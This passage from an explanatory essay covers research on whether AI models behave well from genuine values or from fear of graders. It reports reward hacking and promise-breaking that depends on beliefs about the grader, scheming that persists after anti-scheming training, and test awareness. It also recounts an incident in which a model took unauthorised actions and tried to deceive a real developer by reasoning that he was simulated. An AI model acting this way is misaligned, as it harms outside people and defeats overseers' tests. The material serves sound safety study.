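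At least three motives could lead to a score of 15. The AI might want the reward itself. It might be what Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, which wants some later outcome (many paperclips, in their example) and cooperates now so that it will have influence later. Or it might have a "kludge" of narrower motives, such as passing every test and pleasing whoever rates it, and never consider reward.

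These AIs would write the same program in training, and all would outscore the helpful one. In deployment they could behave very differently. The schemer would look for ways to gain power. The reward-seeker might act as if it were still in training, and the kludge might carry on much as before or do something strange, depending on what was in it.

Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the AI is able to do. For example, an AI might want a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it edits the file, the number goes up, but training uses a different copy of the reward and doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training does strengthen the motive. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a "wireheader", which cares about signals inside itself that training has tied to reward, much as people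 care about happiness, and which would choose to enter Nozick's experience machine.

Training doesn't always produce the motive that would score highest. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying certain hacks that would have been rewarded, so training never reinforced those hacks, just as cocaine's reward has not shaped someone who never took it. They also suggest that an AI caught a few times trying a hack early in training may avoid it for the rest of training, even though a subtler version would score higher.

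That would be a learned aversion in a machine. Mallen and Shlegeris find it somewhat plausible that training often works like this. If it does, they say, their model would be little help, because an AI's motives would depend heavily on the order in which it learned things.

### What researchers can change

The two kinds of dependence that are so hard to separate in people correspond to different experiments on a model.

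| What researchers do | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| Train a copy without the penalty | Historical dependence: whether the model would have developed its restraint anyway |
| Change what a trained model believes about the grader, or about whether anyone is checking | Present dependence: whether its restraint weakens once it believes the cost is gone |
| Read or alter its internal states | Whether a belief about the grader is active when the model doesn't mention it, and whether behaviour depends on that belief |

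The simplest way to change a model's beliefs about a penalty is to remove the penalty and tell the model so. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 follow-up to the behavioral selection model, describes "honest tests" that do this, which are about as close as anyone can get to offering an AI harmless heroin. Developers would give an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container, tell it the truth about the arrangement, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum.

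An AI that cares only about reward on its current task should accept the maximum reward, even if the developers then decide not to release it. But an AI could instead want influence in deployment, and pass up reward to get it. Redwood Research calls both "fitness-seekers", because each wants influence in deployment or something that leads closely to it. The test removes the penalty that would deter a reward-seeker, but an influence-seeker would still turn down the maximum reward for fear of losing its chance of release. An AI with the values its developers intended would turn it down too.

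The AI might also not believe the offer, just as many people who refuse the experience machine don't accept that it works perfectly. Developers could make this worse by training an AI not to grab the reward in honest tests, since it may just learn that such tests are not honest. Redwood Research expects early reward-seekers to be fairly easy to notice, but warns that developers who train away every visible sign of them could end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice.

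### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to change a model's beliefs without making it an offer it might distrust. They tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of its training with rewards. The checkpoints came from a run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

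The researchers gave the checkpoints more training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one set of documents, the automatic grader that scores the model's code prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. (Python treats both kinds of quotation mark the same, so the model has no other reason to favour either.) One copy of the model learns from each set, and both copies then write code. The measure is

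gap = R₁ − R₂

where R₁ is how often the copy uses single quotes if it has learned that the grader likes them, and R₂ is how often the other copy does, having learned that leadership likes them. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap.

The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences. In early trials with documents about only one party's preferences, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing, so a model that switched to single quotes after learning that the grader liked them might have been trying to please the user.

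To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

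The researchers then made 36 altered copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, covering three aspects of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models' preference for the grader grew during training. Their preferences among the other three changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whoever appeared in the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

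A similar experiment tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
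|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore now depends strongly on what it expects the grader to reward. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would have concluded the opposite, because the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one there. A drug survey in a country with strict laws has the same weakness, since it only shows how people behave under those laws.

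These results don't show how the released version of o3 would behave, since safety training might have changed it. They also don't show why the late checkpoint follows the grader. Approval might be its final goal, or a way to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The method may not work for long. In the discussion under the team's online summary, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that more capable models may recognize that the documents are invented.

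### Changing a model's past

The two o3 checkpoints share the same training up to the early one, so they are a little like identical twins who moved to different states. The late checkpoint's greater interest in the grader must have developed during the training in between, but that training included many tasks, and the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

In a narrower comparison, Højmark and colleagues studied models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack, or cheat on tests. They measured how far each model followed the grader's preferences in harmless matters of code style, and compared it with the same model without that training. With the training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

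In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on what else a model learns when its training rewards hacks. Models that learned to hack also behaved worse in unrelated situations. The researchers could reduce this spread by changing the training instructions to describe the hack as permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe the technique as a partial remedy that can still leave a model with unwanted habits.

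Inoculation still rewards the hack, but the hack no longer counts as breaking a rule. Two 15-year-olds might drink the same wine, one because her parents pour her a glass at dinner and the other because he steals a bottle. Both may come to like wine, but only the boy learns that he can get what he wants by breaking rules. If models learn in a similar way, we can't predict an AI's values from the rewards and penalties in its training alone.

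This also makes it harder to remove a penalty from training cleanly. If a developer stops penalising a hack, the model may learn either that the hack is acceptable or that nobody is watching.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. After training, the models schemed much less often in tests, but still sometimes did. They also got better at recognising such tests. The training may have made them less inclined to scheme, or they may have schemed less because they realised they were being tested.

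Højmark and colleagues also mention that the training in that work carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that a model that keeps track of its grader can respond to a penalty by correcting its beliefs about what the grader checks, without changing the rest of its motives. This fits Byrnes's view that penalties tend to teach caution.

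### Replaying an incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations outside the test. The institute had allowed internet access, and the safeguards that usually block such behaviour were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software developer uninvolved in the test. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

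During that run the model had described its target as a simulated character. If it really believed this, the incident might have been a factual mistake, and evidence that the developer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work, and the researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the test.

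After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A questionnaire would have given a very flattering picture of this model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do real harm. The size of this gap depended on how the question was worded, and it was clear in just three models when the question was only whether the developer was real.

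The models' written reasoning makes values and penalties even harder to tell apart. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit thought about real harm. Mythos 5 also produced many bad arguments that the developer was simulated, such as that he must be an AI because he used AI coding tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning.

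Motivated reasoning is a problem for any test of present dependence. To find out whether restraint depends on a belief, researchers have to change the belief, and here they could only try to do that by supplying evidence. If a model explains the evidence away, its belief has not changed, even if it gives the right answer when asked.

### Better behaviour or better guesses

The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the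 institute disagree about whether training or awareness of tests explains the newer models' improvement.

Suppose an old model never suspects a test and misbehaves in 60% of runs. A new model suspects a test in 80% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but it misbehaves in 60% of the remaining runs. Its overall rate is 12% (0.2 × 60%), which looks like a fivefold improvement, although it is no better than the old model when it thinks the situation is real.

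Even if researchers look only at runs in which the new model's output doesn't mention a test, the model may still have detected signs of one. The runs in which it detects none may also differ from the others in ways that affect its behavior. Much the same problem arises when comparing students who fear getting caught with students who don't, because nobody has assigned the fear at random.

Awareness of tests doesn't excuse bad behaviour either. Mythos 5 said its target was simulated when he was a real person, so a model that misbehaves in a test because it thinks the situation is simulated could also misbehave in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

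### Turning down the awareness

Researchers can also look inside a model for awareness of grading and try to suppress that awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to passages from their system card (the report that accompanies a new model) that a reader quotes under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*. Its researchers compared the model's internal activity on contrasting prompts and found three directions in that activity that track awareness of a grader. They then shifted the activity in the opposite directions while the model worked on coding tasks where cheating was easy. With less awareness of a grader, the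 model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage.

Those habits mostly concerned style and presentation. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, which is mildly reassuring. If the model had behaved well only to avoid the grader's penalties, weakening its awareness of the grader should have led to worse behaviour than writing untidy code.

However, Anthropic's three directions track a model's awareness that a program will score its code, which it can have without suspecting that people are testing its honesty. The intervention may also have left some awareness in place. When Anthropic made training tasks look more like real use, some of the habits changed a lot while grader awareness fell only modestly, so other things evidently affect those habits too.

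Even a perfect reading of a model's internal states would describe only the present. Even if it showed that the model wasn't taking the grader into account when it declined to cheat, it could not show whether the model would have declined without earlier penalties. Similarly, a scan of Ruth's brain as she smelled wine could not show that her father drank.

### Restraint through inability

A model may also behave well because it isn't capable of doing much harm. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and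 less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's report, and their review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

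Inability is a separate explanation from values and penalties. A boy who has never met anyone who sells heroin will not take any, and we learn nothing about his character from that. Inability is also the explanation least likely to last, because developers are working hard to make models more capable. If METR is right, the low harm so far is weak evidence about what more capable models would do.

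### An experiment that is possible with models

The experiment with two kinds of town, which nobody can run on children, is much more feasible with models. A developer could train some copies of a model with penalties for cheating and others without, then use invented documents to convince half of each group that graders check for cheating and the other half that they don't.

If copies trained without penalties cheat 30% of the time, and copies trained with penalties cheat 2% of the time whether or not they expect the grader to check, then the penalties have produced something like a lasting aversion. If the penalised copies instead cheat 2% of the time when they expect a check and 30% when they don't, they have learned only to be cautious when they expect a check.

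This comparison is flawed because the second group of copies will learn to cheat if cheating raises the score and nobody penalises it, much as children in the town with harmless heroin might learn to like the drug. The developer would need a third group that trained on tasks where cheating was impossible. Even this group would have read a great deal about cheating, most of it disapproving, before its training with rewards began. To see what a model would be like without any exposure to human penalties, the developer would have to remove that text too, and the resulting model might be too different from the others to compare.

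The results would also apply only to similar tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested, and Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that was motivated to reward hack when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. A model could have a real aversion to cheating on tests without being averse to cheating in an office.

An AI's motives may also keep changing after testing ends. Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI whose many copies read and write to a shared memory, so ideas spread among them somewhat as they do in a human culture. One copy could pick up a liking or a contempt for shortcuts from another, as the boy learned from his friends to despise crack users.
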